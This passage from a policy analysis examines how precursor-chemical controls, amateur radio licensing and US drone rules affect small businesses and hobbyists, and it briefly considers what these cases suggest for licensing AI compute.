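Business customers, including very small ones, need no licence, but the seller must check their identity, record their trade and judge whether the purchase fits it. For repeat orders of the same product, the seller has to check only every 18 months. A sole trader who can show a business reason therefore gets better access than a hobbyist buying the same bottle. The rules mainly separate professional buyers from private ones, rather than large firms from small ones.

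Some American suppliers of cold medicine also restricted supply. One individual told the DEA that a pharmacy had refused to carry such products because of the logbook and that distributors were limiting supplies, and asked the agency to make them provide the medicines. The DEA answered in the Federal Register that it had no authority to do so. Wallace's iodine distributor also restricted supply, though the DEA had warned it beforehand.

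These anecdotes confirm that the mechanism exists and can affect a small manufacturer as well as a private customer, but nobody seems to have counted the refusals.

### Did the controls work?

Whether the burden was proportionate depends partly on what the controls achieved. Two studies of methamphetamine provide evidence, one on action against wholesale suppliers and the other on retail sales limits.

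Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) examined the wholesale case in *The War on Drugs*. In mid-1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers thought to provide more than half of the precursors for methamphetamine in the United States. They found that after the shutdown, the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions dropped by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. They found no substantial fall in property or violent crime.

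The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had nearly done so within eighteen. The study has no unaffected states to compare with, so it assumes that nothing else changed at the same time. The sudden jump in prices makes that assumption fairly plausible for the first few months.

For the retail limits, Dobkin and colleagues could use a better design, because states adopted their laws at different times. In its simplest form their model is

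*Y*ₛₜ = *β* × law*ₛₜ* + *α*ₛ + *γ*ₜ + *ε*ₛₜ

where *Y*ₛₜ is an outcome, such as the number of laboratories that police discovered in state *s* in month *t*. The law variable is 0 before the state's restrictions begin and 1 afterwards. The term *α*ₛ absorbs lasting differences between states, *γ*ₜ absorbs changes that affect the whole country in a given month, and *ε*ₛₜ is whatever remains. The coefficient *β* is then the effect of the law. Later versions of the model also allow each state its own trend.

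The laws cut the number of laboratories that police discovered by 36%, or about five a month per state from an average of 13.9. Discoveries fell by 32% for laboratories that could make less than two ounces at a time and by 54% for those that could make two to eight ounces. The fall for larger laboratories was 22%, which was not statistically significant. Police discoveries are an imperfect measure of how many laboratories exist. Some police forces used the logbooks to find repeat buyers, which should have raised the rate of discovery, so the actual number of laboratories may have fallen by more than 36%.

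The controls seem to have had little effect on methamphetamine users. Dobkin and colleagues found no rise in the drug's price, no drop in its purity and no significant change in arrests or in positive drug tests at work or among hospital patients. They think supplies from outside the state, especially from Mexico, replaced the lost local supply.

Small laboratories' limited share of supply may explain much of this. The DEA estimated that laboratories able to produce less than ten pounds supplied about 35% of the methamphetamine consumed in the United States in 2004. Dobkin and colleagues estimate that the laws reduced production capacity within a state by 26%. If these laboratories' output had fallen by the same proportion, total supply would have fallen by only about 9%, even if imports had stayed the same. The workplace tests can rule out a change in use of 10% or more, so a 9% fall would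 have been close to the limit of what they could detect.

The fall in laboratories lasted through the first year after the laws took effect but later partly reversed. A 2013 report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, found that laboratory incidents were rising again after the steep decline of the mid-2000s. *GAO study and consumer polls find conflicting results in limiting pseudoephedrine access* (Pharmaceutical Commerce, 2013) attributes the rise partly to groups of people who each bought a small legal amount of pseudoephedrine and pooled it. *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control* (Blemings and Cunningham, 2024) reviews the wider research and judges that precursor controls were probably cost-effective at first, before illegal producers adjusted.

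### Wholesale action or limits at the till

The wholesale action looks much better on these numbers. It targeted two suppliers and cut drug use sharply for some months, while the retail rules put a permanent duty on every shop selling the medicines and every customer buying them, with no detectable effect on use. Wholesale control also suits these chemicals because making ephedrine and pseudoephedrine takes large-scale industry, so there are few producers to watch. This supports placing duties upstream, where few small actors are involved.

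But the comparison is not quite fair, because in 1995 the DEA happened to find two suppliers with an enormous share of the market, and it couldn't repeat that every year. Stricter wholesale rules also helped create the retail problem. Congress regulated bulk powder in 1988 and some tablets in 1993, and each time illegal producers moved to whatever remained uncontrolled. Laws in 1996 and 2000 tightened the limits on larger sales but exempted medicines in blister packs (sealed sheets of pills), and producers then turned to ordinary cold medicines.

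Defenders of the retail rules can therefore argue that small sales were a route for diversion and that producers exploited the exemption for small packages. The iodine threshold had the same weakness, because traffickers could buy repeatedly just below it. The 36% fall in laboratories supports the defenders' argument, since limits on shop purchases could hardly have closed laboratories that got their ingredients elsewhere.

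Some small businesses also did harm. A DEA news release describes David and Carol Conkey, a California couple whose firm, Alpha Chemical Supply, distributed thousands of pounds of precursors between 1992 and 2001. A jury found that they knew, or had reasonable cause to believe, that buyers would use the chemicals to make methamphetamine. An exemption based on number of employees would have covered their firm, but one based on quantity sold might not have.

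The defence is convincing for the local harm from small laboratories, such as fires and toxic waste. Neighbours gain when a laboratory closes, even if its customers switch to imported drugs. The defence is much weaker if the aim was to reduce methamphetamine use, and it doesn't justify every rule that shops had to follow. The states adopted purchase limits, identification checks, logbooks and counter storage so close together that Dobkin and colleagues treated them as a single package, so we can't tell from their 36% estimate whether purchase limits alone would have achieved most of the gain with less work for small shops.

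## How did amateur radio keep access for individuals?

Individuals in the United States kept access to radio mainly because the government licensed operators and left most equipment unregulated. Anyone who passes a short exam may build and run a powerful transmitter, and the licence costs a few dollars a year. The government allows this even though a careless or malicious operator can drown out distress calls or transmissions from aircraft and firefighters. The arrangement has lasted more than a century, apart from two wartime shutdowns. Amateurs have fared worse when regulators controlled equipment or exports instead, sometimes in response to harm that other people had caused.

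### The bargain of 1912

Until late 1912, anyone in the United States could set up a transmitter and use any wavelength. The bill that ended this freedom reached Congress in December 1911 and made no provision for amateurs. Congress amended it to recognise them, but generally limited them to a wavelength of 200 metres. The magazine publisher Hugo Gernsback claimed to have been the first to suggest this limit, in an editorial.

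*An Act to regulate radio communication* (U.S. Congress, 1912) required a licence for anyone whose signals crossed state lines or interfered with signals from another state. It limited stations that did no commercial business to wavelengths of at most 200 metres and power of at most one kilowatt. Companies that sent messages commercially, or experimented to develop commercial equipment, were exempt from both limits.

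A wavelength of 200 metres corresponds to a frequency of 1.5 megahertz (MHz). Engineers then believed that long distances required longer waves, so hardly anyone else wanted the part of the spectrum that Congress had given amateurs. The Navy and the radio companies therefore gave up very little.

The act was also fairly lenient with beginners. Most station owners risked a $100 penalty if their signal spread too widely across the spectrum, but an amateur owed nothing until the government had tested the transmitter, given written notice and allowed time to adjust it. A station needed no licence if its signals stayed within one state and didn't disturb reception from outside. Under Department of Commerce and Labor regulations, owners who were unsure whether they needed a licence could ask the district radio inspector in writing. This would have made the rules easier to learn.

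The short waves turned out to be valuable. In December 1921 a listener in Scotland picked up American amateurs, and two years later American and French amateurs held a two-way conversation across the Atlantic on about 110 metres. Companies and governments then wanted short waves too, and in 1927 an international conference in Washington confined amateurs to a set of narrow bands, which preserved their access but took away most of their spectrum.

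Amateurs twice lost all access to the air. Every licence under the 1912 act let the president close stations in wartime, and in April 1917 the government shut down all amateur stations, as *United States Early Radio History* (2007) recounts. Amateurs could not transmit again until the autumn of 1919. The government shut them down again after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 and began to let them back on the air in 1945. The act promised owners just compensation if a government department took over their station, but it is less clear that it promised anything to a hobbyist whose station was only closed.

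After the First World War, the Navy sought lasting control of radio. Amateurs lobbied against this through their national association, the American Radio Relay League (ARRL), so that they could return to the air.

### What amateurs get and what they give up

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issues three classes of amateur licence. The Technician exam has 35 multiple-choice questions, and a candidate needs 26 right answers to pass. Technicians mostly use frequencies above 30 MHz, where signals usually stay within a region. Passing the General exam, which is the same length, gives access to most of the shortwave bands, which reach other continents. Passing the 50-question Amateur Extra exam gives access to the rest. The FCC stopped requiring Morse code in 2007.

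Volunteers have run the exams since the 1980s. Three licensed amateurs supervise each session, and a committee of the volunteer organisations maintains the list of possible questions, which anyone can study in advance. In February 2026 the committee withdrew three questions, according to ARRL's *Recent News* (2026).

In 2022 the FCC introduced a $35 application fee, after first proposing $50. A licence lasts ten years and an exam session often costs about $15, so a new amateur pays roughly $5 a year, compared with $1,850 for a chemical distributor with one location. Studying is probably a bigger burden than the fees, but most of that time goes on electronics and operating practice that a hobbyist would want to learn anyway.

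In return, amateurs have wide technical freedom. They may design, build and modify their own transmitters without FCC certification, and may use up to 1,500 watts on many bands. A company that sells Wi-Fi routers must get each model certified, even though a router transmits at a watt or less.

Amateurs must give their call sign at least every ten minutes during a conversation and again at the end. They may not send messages for pay or for a business in which they have a financial interest, and they generally may not use codes to hide what a message means. The ban on hidden meaning lets any listener check whether a station is obeying the other rules. These restrictions also limit access, since an amateur can't use these bands for a private conversation or to start a company.

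Unlike amateur radio, the General Mobile Radio Service (GMRS), a two-way service that families often use, requires no exam for a licence. Its users must buy certified radios. In August 2026 the FCC cited a Georgia man for linking nearly two dozen GMRS repeaters, stations that pick up a signal and retransmit it over a wider area. According to ARRL's *FCC Cites GMRS Licensee for Illegal Linked Repeater Network* (2026), more than 300,000 licensees share only eight pairs of repeater channels, and the FCC said the service works only when local users can hear each other and cooperate. Amateurs may link repeaters, but they have far more spectrum, so the exam only partly explains their greater freedom.

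Amateur radio also benefits the public. When Hurricane Helene cut communications in North Carolina in 2024, amateurs relayed supply requests, news of road closures and personal messages, according to ARRL. ARRL has an interest in telling such stories, but emergency service has been an official purpose of amateur radio for decades, and it gives officials a reason to protect the hobby.

Amateurs also have an association, ARRL, to represent them when a rule aimed at others would unintentionally affect them. In January 2026, after ARRL asked for an exemption, the FCC released a draft order that would exempt amateurs from new requirements to report ties to foreign adversaries (This Week in Amateur Radio, *FCC Poised to Exempt Amateurs from Foreign Adversary Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The makers of Polar Pure had no such association when the DEA tightened its iodine rules.

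### Volunteer monitors

Amateurs do much of their own policing. ARRL's *Volunteer Monitor Program* describes a formal scheme that the FCC proposed after closing regional offices and cutting its field staff. ARRL trains volunteers to listen to the bands and collect evidence, and it refers flagrant cases to the FCC, which gives them priority. Most problems need only an advisory notice, which is an informal attempt to settle the matter before the FCC gets involved.

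In January 2021 the monitors listened to shortwave bands for 2,277 hours and to higher frequencies for 2,162 hours, and the programme's coordinator issued 11 notices, according to ARRL's *January 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021). Several notices went to people transmitting on frequencies that their class of licence didn't cover. About one notice per 400 hours of listening suggests that most amateurs obey the rules, though monitors can't hear everything.

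Paying volunteers $20 an hour for those 4,439 hours would have cost about $89,000. The system therefore costs more than the low licence fee suggests. Volunteers bear part of the burden, giving their time because they enjoy the hobby and want to protect it.

Serious cases go to FCC agents, who can find a transmitter with directional antennas. Each antenna gives a bearing, and the transmitter lies where two bearings cross. At ten kilometres, a one-degree error shifts the bearing line by only about 175 metres, so agents can finish the search by car. In March 2025, agents from the New York field office used direction-finding in a case against a licensed amateur. The FCC later accused him of unauthorised transmissions and of refusing an inspection, as ARRL's *FCC Issues Notice of Violation for Unauthorized One-Way Transmissions and Denial of Inspection* (2025) reports.

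### A $34,000 fine

Few amateurs are fined, but the penalty can be severe. In its *Forfeiture Order* (2025), the FCC fined Jason Frawley, an Idaho amateur, $34,000 for transmitting on a government frequency that firefighters were using to direct aircraft during a wildfire in July 2021. Frawley called himself "comm tech" on the air and warned the firefighters of hazards at a radio site. The fire's operations chief eventually drove from the scene to a nearby airstrip, found Frawley and told him to stop.

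Frawley said that he had been trying to help, that he had transmitted six times rather than eight, and that the exchanges lasted less than a minute in total. The FCC replied that it counts days rather than transmissions. It charged $10,000 for each of two days of unauthorised operation and $7,000 for each of two days of interference:

2 × $10,000 + 2 × $7,000 = $34,000

The FCC accepted that Frawley's finances alone could justify a smaller fine, but refused to reduce it because of the danger to firefighters. One commissioner dissented. ARRL's *FCC Upholds Record $34,000 Forfeiture Against Amateur Licensee* describes the fine as a record.

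The same base amounts apply to companies. The FCC cited a fine against the firm Air-Tel as a precedent for the $10,000 daily charge. Such amounts burden individuals more unless the agency adjusts them for ability to pay, though the seriousness of Frawley's offence was a fair reason not to adjust them.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the FCC's fines do not violate the constitutional right to a jury trial (Congressional Research Service, *FCC v. AT&T*, 2026). The fines are not binding in themselves, and anyone who refuses to pay is entitled to a jury trial before the government can collect, according to Coats (*SCOTUS Rules FCC Penalties Require Jury to Collect*, 2026). This right is worth more to AT&T than to an amateur, whose legal fees could easily equal the fine.

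People who broadcast without a licence face much larger fines. In the year to September 2025, the FCC issued six final penalties against pirate radio stations, totalling more than $5 million, or over $800,000 each on average, as In Compliance reports. Many of these operators probably can't pay that much. When the FCC affirmed three smaller fines totalling $60,000 in October 2026, Radio Ink's *FCC Affirms $60K in Pirate Radio Fines in the Northeast* (2026) called collection "the open question". Pirate broadcasters are mostly small actors too, so cheap access for licensed amateurs has coexisted with harsh penalties for people without a licence.

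### Amplifiers and Citizens Band

In the 1970s millions of Americans bought Citizens Band (CB) radios, which needed a licence but no exam. CB users could legally transmit at only about 4 watts, but many exceeded the limit by adding an amplifier. The CB channels are near 27 MHz, just below an amateur band that starts at 28 MHz, so an amplifier made for amateurs could easily boost a CB radio too.

In 1978 the FCC banned the sale of new amplifiers that worked anywhere between 24 and 35 MHz. The ban covered the whole of the neighbouring amateur band, although amateurs were not the main offenders. They could still build their own amplifiers and keep using any they had bought before April 28, 1978, but those without the skill to build one could no longer buy a new one. In 2006 the FCC allowed manufacturers to sell amplifiers for that band, provided they did not amplify signals between 26 and 28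 MHz. It did not delete the obsolete clause protecting the pre-1978 amplifiers until February 2026, according to This Week in Amateur Radio's *Obsolete Part 97 Rules Deleted Today* (2026).

The FCC controlled amplifiers because its agents could not visit millions of CB users, many of whom had no licence and gave no call sign, but could inspect a few manufacturers. Like many chokepoint controls, this one had the weakness that manufacturers can't tell which buyers will misuse the product. The narrower rule of 2006 was better because it blocked the CB frequencies but not the amateur ones.

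CB is also evidence that a cheap personal licence doesn't work by itself. So many people ignored the CB licence that the FCC abolished it in 1983.

### Locked routers

Wi-Fi routers raised the same problem with software. Some people had modified wireless equipment in ways that caused interference with weather radar at airports. In 2014 the FCC ordered manufacturers of equipment for the 5,000 MHz Wi-Fi band to prevent users from making software changes that took the radio outside its approved settings. In March 2015 its staff went further and asked manufacturers how they would keep users from installing DD-WRT, a free replacement for a router's built-in software.

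Hobbyists and researchers objected because they use replacement software to fix security holes, test new network designs and keep old routers working. Some licensed amateurs install their own software on Wi-Fi equipment to build emergency networks on amateur frequencies. The FCC removed the reference to DD-WRT in November 2015 and said it had not meant to ban replacement software.

But manufacturers could still comply by locking everything, which is simpler than carefully designing a lock for only the radio settings. TP-Link, one of the largest router manufacturers, did this on routers for the US market in 2016. Although the legal duty was TP-Link's, its customers bore much of the burden because they lost access.

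The FCC then helped reverse the effect of its own rule. TP-Link had also sold routers with a setting that let US users exceed US power limits, and in August 2016 it agreed to pay $200,000 to settle that case. As part of the settlement, it promised to work with chip manufacturers and open-source developers so that customers could install other software. That promise probably mattered more to users than the payment, which was small for a company of TP-Link's size. Locks built into AI chips could cause similar trouble if designers lock more of the chip than the rule requires.

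### Satellites and export rules

Amateurs have built satellites since 1961, and many of the American ones came from AMSAT, a volunteer organisation founded in 1969. Its projects long relied on partners in Germany, Canada, Japan and elsewhere. From 1999 the United States controlled communications satellites and their parts as munitions, so sending technical details to a foreign volunteer could count as an arms export.

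A large satellite company can employ export lawyers and apply for licences, but under the same rules, volunteers who design by email risk penalties, including prison, for discussing an antenna with a friend abroad. AMSAT's members found international projects much harder to run as a result. In 2014 the government moved most civilian satellites to the Commerce Department's less severe export rules, but those may still require licences.

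Some amateurs kept their work outside US export controls by publishing all of it. The rules generally do not cover information freely available to the public, a principle that also became important for encryption code. Open Research Institute, a non-profit that grew out of an AMSAT project, asked the State Department to rule on its open-source satellite designs, and in 2020 the department found that the arms-export rules did not cover them. Others in AMSAT also turned to open designs.

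Publishing a design costs very little and suits hobbyists, who seldom have trade secrets to protect, but it would suit a start-up much less well. It also gives the design to everyone, including the people export controls are meant to stop. That is acceptable for a small amateur satellite, but it would defeat the purpose of controlling a dangerous design.

### Would a personal licence work for compute?

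The amateur licence worked because most violations are easy to notice. A bad signal disturbs other people using the frequency, and they can record it or take a bearing on the transmitter as evidence. Compute is harder to police because neighbours can't detect a training run. The owner of a data centre can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but usage alone doesn't show whether the customer is designing a medicine or a weapon. Outsiders can often notice a very large cluster from its electricity use and chip purchases, but they usually can't tell what it is for.

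Radio interference also ends when the operator stops transmitting, and it is often local. However, shortwave signals can cause interference on another continent, and a few seconds of interference can do lasting harm if a firefighter misses a warning. Stopping an AI training run likewise prevents further training, but once someone has published or stolen a finished model, nobody can reliably recall the copies, and people anywhere can use them to do harm.

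Self-policing depends on self-interest. Amateurs share their bands, so one bad operator spoils the hobby for the others. They also know that companies want their spectrum. In 2026 the FCC let a satellite operator use amateur frequencies in emergencies, though only on five narrow channels and for up to 24 hours at a time, according to ARRL (2026). Amateurs would find it harder to resist such requests if their hobby had a reputation for chaos. People who rent AI chips have much less reason to watch each other, because one customer's misuse doesn't slow down another customer's work. A university cluster is closer to amateur radio, since colleagues share a limited resource and can often see who is running what. Open-source AI developers also have some incentive to police each other, because a scandal could bring stricter rules for all of them, but they have no equivalent of a shared band where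 they can hear what others are doing.

Licensing exams are better at preventing mistakes than deliberate misuse. Most amateur radio violations are mistakes or bad manners, which training and a polite notice can correct. Someone who wants to misuse AI could pass an exam and still do so. A licence would still give investigators that person's name, unless they rented chips through someone else's company.

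The amount of harm one person can do also matters. The power limit keeps most amateur radio mistakes small. Hardware similarly limits a hobbyist training a model on one graphics card, and the case for requiring any licence is weak. A 35-question exam and volunteer monitoring would be far too little for a cluster large enough to train the most capable models. The amateur licence is probably a poor template for either case, but the practice of warning people before fining them would be worth copying for small users of compute.

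## Who bears the cost of drone rules?

The US government estimates that hobbyists bear most of the cost of its main rule on identifying drones in flight. Small businesses have done better because an earlier rule made it much cheaper for them to start flying. In December 2025 the government began to close the US market to new foreign drones, which could be a bigger loss for both groups.

A drone that photographs roofs can also stray into the path of an aeroplane, drop drugs into a prison yard or carry a small bomb. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates drone flights, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates drones' radios.

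### How hobbyists came under the rules

For decades Americans flew model aircraft without federal permission. A 2012 law barred the FAA from making new rules about models that hobbyists flew under a community safety code. Cheap camera drones then attracted hundreds of thousands of people who had never joined a flying club. In December 2015 the FAA told hobbyists to register if they flew anything heavier than 0.55 pounds (250 grams). Registration cost $5 for three years and covered all of a hobbyist's aircraft, but the civil penalty for failing to register could reach $27,500.

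John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist, represented himself in a lawsuit against the FAA and won. In *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the 2012 law prohibited the FAA's registration rule for hobbyists, and it struck the rule down. Congress restored registration seven months later, in a defence bill passed that December, and replaced the 2012 law in 2018. The FAA (2021) noted in its final rule on drone identification that the new law lets it apply such rules to hobby flights.

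Registration itself was a very light burden, but it mattered more later, when the FAA tied the duty to identify a drone in flight to the duty to register it.

### A test instead of an exemption

Rules for businesses became easier to meet over the same period. Before August 2016, a photographer who wanted to sell aerial pictures had to petition the FAA for an exemption from rules meant for crewed aircraft. The drone's pilot generally also needed a licence to fly crewed aircraft, which costs thousands of dollars. More than 5,500 operators obtained permission this way.

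The FAA then introduced Part 107, a set of standard rules for drones under 55 pounds. A pilot who passes a 60-question test, which costs about $175, may now fly for pay without asking the FAA to approve each job, as long as the drone stays within sight. Riskier flights can still require a waiver.

This was a large cut in the fixed cost of entry, which helps small firms most. If the old requirements cost $5,000, the cost of entry for a photographer with $50,000 in annual revenue would have fallen from 10% of a year's revenue to 0.35%. Small firms seem to have used the new system. The FAA cites an industry analysis in which 92% of Part 107 waivers went to organisations with fewer than 100 employees, although waivers cover only unusual flights.

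Part 107 also applies to people who wouldn't call themselves businesses. Someone who films a charity's fundraising walk as a favour needs the certificate, because the flight isn't purely recreational. The $175 test may be enough to make them decline.

### The 2019 plan for paid subscriptions

A police officer who sees a drone over a stadium usually can't tell who is flying it, since the registration number is legible only from close up. Remote ID is the FAA's answer. The drone transmits its identity and position during flight, somewhat like a number plate that people can read at a distance. (Some proposals for location checks on AI chips have a similar aim.)

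FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019) proposed doing this mainly over the internet. Most drones would have had to send their data to a private company that the owner subscribed to. Drones with the fullest equipment would also have broadcast the data by radio. A cheaper category would have used only the internet and could not have flown more than 400 feet from its operator. Anything without Remote ID could have flown only at approved sites, and only recognised hobby organisations could have applied for one. They would have had twelve months to apply, after which the number of sites could not have grown.

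The FAA expected subscriptions to cost $241.7 million over ten years, of which hobbyists would pay $148.0 million and Part 107 operators $93.8 million. It expected another $135.9 million in travel costs for hobbyists whose usual flying site did not win approval. The FAA assumed that a tenth of club members would each drive an extra 32 miles per outing, 52 times a year, or 1,664 extra miles a year. These few members would bear a heavy burden that the average cost per hobbyist does not show.

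Instead of paying for the subscription, a large operator such as a delivery company could apply to run its own identification service. The FAA estimated that the application would take 1,000 hours of work at $92.72 an hour, or about $93,000. A company planning thousands of deliveries a day could consider spending that much, but a hobbyist couldn't.

### What hobbyists and Wing wanted

Many of the roughly 53,000 comments came from hobbyists, who objected to the cost of subscriptions and internet service and pointed out that no off-the-shelf product existed to upgrade most model aircraft. Some predicted that people would give up the hobby. The Mercatus Center's *Refine the FAA's Remote ID Rules to Ensure Aviation Safety* supported Remote ID in general but opposed a universal internet requirement. It argued that drones far from airports pose very little risk to other aircraft, and that a radio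 broadcast might be enough for police to identify a suspicious drone.

Wing, the drone-delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, wanted to keep the internet option. Its *Broadcast-Only Remote Identification of Drones May Have Unintended Consequences for American Consumers* warned that anyone tracking a delivery drone's broadcast could work out where customers live and when their packages arrive. An internet service could show a passer-by the drone's identity while reserving its flight history for the police. Wing asked the FAA to accept either method and welcomed the agency's changes for hobbyists.

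Wing's request for a choice of methods was reasonable, because it would have spared hobbyists the subscription without forcing delivery companies to broadcast. The FAA instead dropped the internet requirement and made everyone broadcast. It admitted it had not foreseen many of the technical problems commenters raised. A large company therefore got less of what it wanted than the hobbyists did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that incumbents usually shape such rules to suit themselves.

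### The final rule

Since September 2023 a drone owner has had three ways to comply with the Remote ID rule. The owner can buy a drone with Remote ID built in, attach a separate broadcast module to an older or home-made one, or fly without Remote ID at a recognised site. The FAA dropped the twelve-month deadline for site applications and let schools and universities apply as well as hobby organisations. It also abandoned a plan to make hobbyists register each aircraft separately.

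Drones weighing 0.55 pounds or less are exempt if their owners fly them only for fun. The Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, sells several models that weigh 249 grams, just under the limit. Staying under the limit this way resembles French firms' practice of stopping at 49 employees, but it does less damage and may even be useful, since a lighter drone is less likely to injure someone badly if it hits them. The exemption doesn't help businesses, because a Part 107 operator must register even the lightest drone, and a registered drone needs Remote ID.

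The FAA's estimates for the two versions cover ten years, with later costs discounted at 3% a year:

| Who pays | 2019 proposal | 2021 final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | $289.6 million | $164.3 million |
| Part 107 operators | $98.0 million | $16.9 million |
| Manufacturers | $134.6 million | $33.8 million |
| FAA | $57.0 million | $12.1 million |
| Others | $4.8 million | $3.5 million |
| Total | $584.0 million | $230.7 million |

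The comments reduced the total cost by about 60%, while the hobbyists' share seems to have risen from 50% to 71%. Most of that rise comes from a change in the accounting. In 2019 the FAA counted the cost of building Remote ID into drones as the manufacturers' expense, and in 2021 it counted that cost as the owners'. If the $62.1 million of built-in equipment were still counted as the manufacturers' expense, hobbyists would pay 49% of the final rule's cost, almost the same share as in 2019.

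The 2021 accounting is probably closer to the truth about incidence, since every manufacturer faces the same requirement and can pass the cost on.

The final rule costs hobbyists about $19 million a year, or roughly $16 for each of the 1.2 million hobby drones that Wing reported as registered. This average is misleading because more than half of the hobbyists' cost is still travel to recognised sites, while someone who buys a new drone may never notice the Remote ID inside it. The FAA estimated that a broadcast module would cost $50, but early modules often cost more and were hard to find. In September 2023 the FAA put off enforcement for six months, partly because of the shortage.

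Manufacturers pay less in total, but their costs are largely fixed because each new model needs a declaration that it meets the standard, however many units are sold. The FAA expected manufacturers to declare about 1,430 models over the ten years at a cost of $31.5 million, or about $22,000 a model. At that average, a company that sells 100,000 units of one model would pay 22 cents per unit, while a workshop that sells 200 would pay $110. Home-built aircraft are exempt from the production rules, so a hobbyist building one for personal use avoids this cost.

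Whether these costs are proportionate depends on benefits that the FAA mostly did not estimate in dollars. The only saving it quantified was $3.6 million in its own investigators' time, less than 2% of the rule's cost. It relied instead on the value of helping police tell careless pilots from dangerous ones. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that the local police it interviewed knew little about Remote ID, so police can't have used it much, at least in the early years. A determined attacker can also switch the signal off. A silent drone is suspicious once most others broadcast, which limits this weakness, but the owners who pay for Remote ID are still mostly people the police needn't worry about.

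### The privacy challenge

Remote ID also reduces drone users' privacy, which none of these estimates include. A drone with built-in Remote ID broadcasts the position of the person controlling it, and a module broadcasts the take-off point, which may be a hobbyist's back garden. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone app can pick up the signal. Owners of drones with built-in Remote ID may broadcast a temporary code instead of a serial number, but their position is still public.

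Tyler Brennan and his company RaceDayQuads, which sells racing drones in Orlando, asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the Remote ID rule. Three judges unanimously refused in *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson* (2022), better known as RaceDayQuads v. FAA. Brennan had argued that Remote ID was constant, warrantless surveillance that violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. The court said drone pilots generally can't expect the location of their drones to be private during flight, as AVweb's *Court Upholds Remote ID For Drones* reported. It called sharing information during a flight a "far cry" from continuous surveillance, according to Bloomberg Law's *FAA Rule Requiring Remote ID of Drones Deemed Constitutional*. The judges also rejected his complaints about how the FAA had made the rule.

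The ruling settles whether the government may require the broadcast, but not whether hobbyists should have to reveal their position to strangers as well as to the police. Wing's objection raises the same problem for customers. A more private design would probably have needed the network that hobbyists opposed because of its cost.

### Who gets fined

In its summary of drone enforcement for 2025, the FAA (2026) reported 18 fines ranging from $1,771 to $36,770. The largest, for flying near emergency aircraft at a wildfire, was close in size to the FCC's record fine against the radio amateur Jason Frawley. Other fines were for flights near the Super Bowl, over a music festival and near President Trump's Mar-a-Lago estate. The FAA also suspended or revoked the certificates of eight pilots. The maximum fine is $75,000 per violation.

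Very few people face such penalties. The FAA (2024) had earlier proposed $341,413 in fines against 27 people, or about $12,600 each. If the 18 fines averaged that much, they would come to about 19 cents a year per registered hobby drone. The risk is even lower for a hobbyist who flies a small drone in an empty field.

According to DroneXL (2026), everyone in the 2025 list of fines lacked both a Part 107 certificate and a required registration. The FAA can punish certified pilots by suspending their certificates instead, so their absence from the list doesn't show that they behave better. A suspension stops all drone income for a photographer who works alone, while a large survey company can send another pilot.

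DroneXL (2026) also reports two much bigger cases outside the 2025 list, a $270,000 fine on a Colorado property developer for using drones to harass homeless people and a permanent ban on a Philadelphia hobbyist after years of violations and $182,000 in proposed fines. The developer's fine shows that the FAA pursues businesses, though most of the cases it publicises involve individuals.

Enforcement is becoming stricter. Until recently the FAA often settled minor cases by teaching the pilot the rules, much as volunteer monitors do in amateur radio. According to AAAE's *FAA Establishes New Policy Aimed at Increasing Enforcement Actions*, in January 2026 the agency made enforcement action mandatory whenever a flight endangers the public, breaks airspace restrictions or furthers another crime. A beginner who enters restricted airspace by mistake may now face a penalty where a warning might have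 been enough.

In April the FAA added a faster procedure, the Drone Expedited and Targeted Enforcement Response programme. Eligible first-time offenders can get a reduced fine or a shorter suspension if they admit liability and give up their right to appeal, according to the FAA. Ordinarily, managers and then lawyers review an investigator's report before the FAA proposes a penalty, and the Federal Register notice on the programme describes the delay as a problem. A quick settlement will suit many people who know they broke the rules. But, as with FCC fines, someone with a good defence may also settle because a lawyer would cost more than the fine.

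### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

Most routine drone flights must stay within the pilot's sight. A company that wants to fly further, to deliver packages or inspect a long pipeline, needs individual FAA approval, much as photographers did before Part 107. The FAA proposed standard rules for such flights, called Part 108, in August 2025, and its deadline for the final version is 7 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the White House began reviewing the final version on 10 July and was still reviewing it as of 3 December.

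The proposal sets duties partly by fleet size. An operator with a simple permit could fly up to 25 active drones for farming, surveying or public-service work, or up to 100 for package delivery. Larger fleets would need a certificate, which brings closer FAA supervision and a formal system for managing safety. This should keep costs down for a farmer with three drones and put the heaviest duties on companies like Wing. Fleet size is also a better guide to risk than the number of employees. Some delivery companies may well stop at 100 drones for a while, or split their fleets between subsidiaries.

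Part 108 would still be harder on small operators than Part 107. The proposal would require operators to fly drones that the manufacturers had declared compliant with new technical standards, and to use an automated service to keep their flights apart. The service could bring back something like the subscriptions that hobbyists defeated in 2020, though only for flights beyond the operator's sight, where the case for a network is much stronger.

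Some of the burden would fall on people who have no drones. In certain circumstances, the proposal would make crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position give way to drones. Ryan notes exceptions near airports, in busy airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The owner of an old light aircraft would then have to buy a transmitter or give way to delivery drones, so a small actor could be paying for the growth of large companies. The FAA reopened comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026.

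### The restriction on foreign drones

In December 2025 the FCC added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List of equipment it considers a threat to national security. New models on the list can't get the radio approval they need for legal sale in the United States. People could keep flying the drones they owned, and shops could keep selling models the FCC had already approved.

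As with other bans, the main burden is lost access. The FAA estimated in its 2021 rule that foreign companies made 87.6% of the small drones sold in the United States. By July 2026, some new models were missing from American shops. *Americans Are Missing Out On Yet Another Great Budget-Friendly Drone* (Mhatre, 2026) describes one of them, the Potensic Atom 3, a low-cost camera drone that nobody may legally sell in the country. The restriction on components also affects people who build their own racing drones and small American manufacturers that use foreign motors or batteries.

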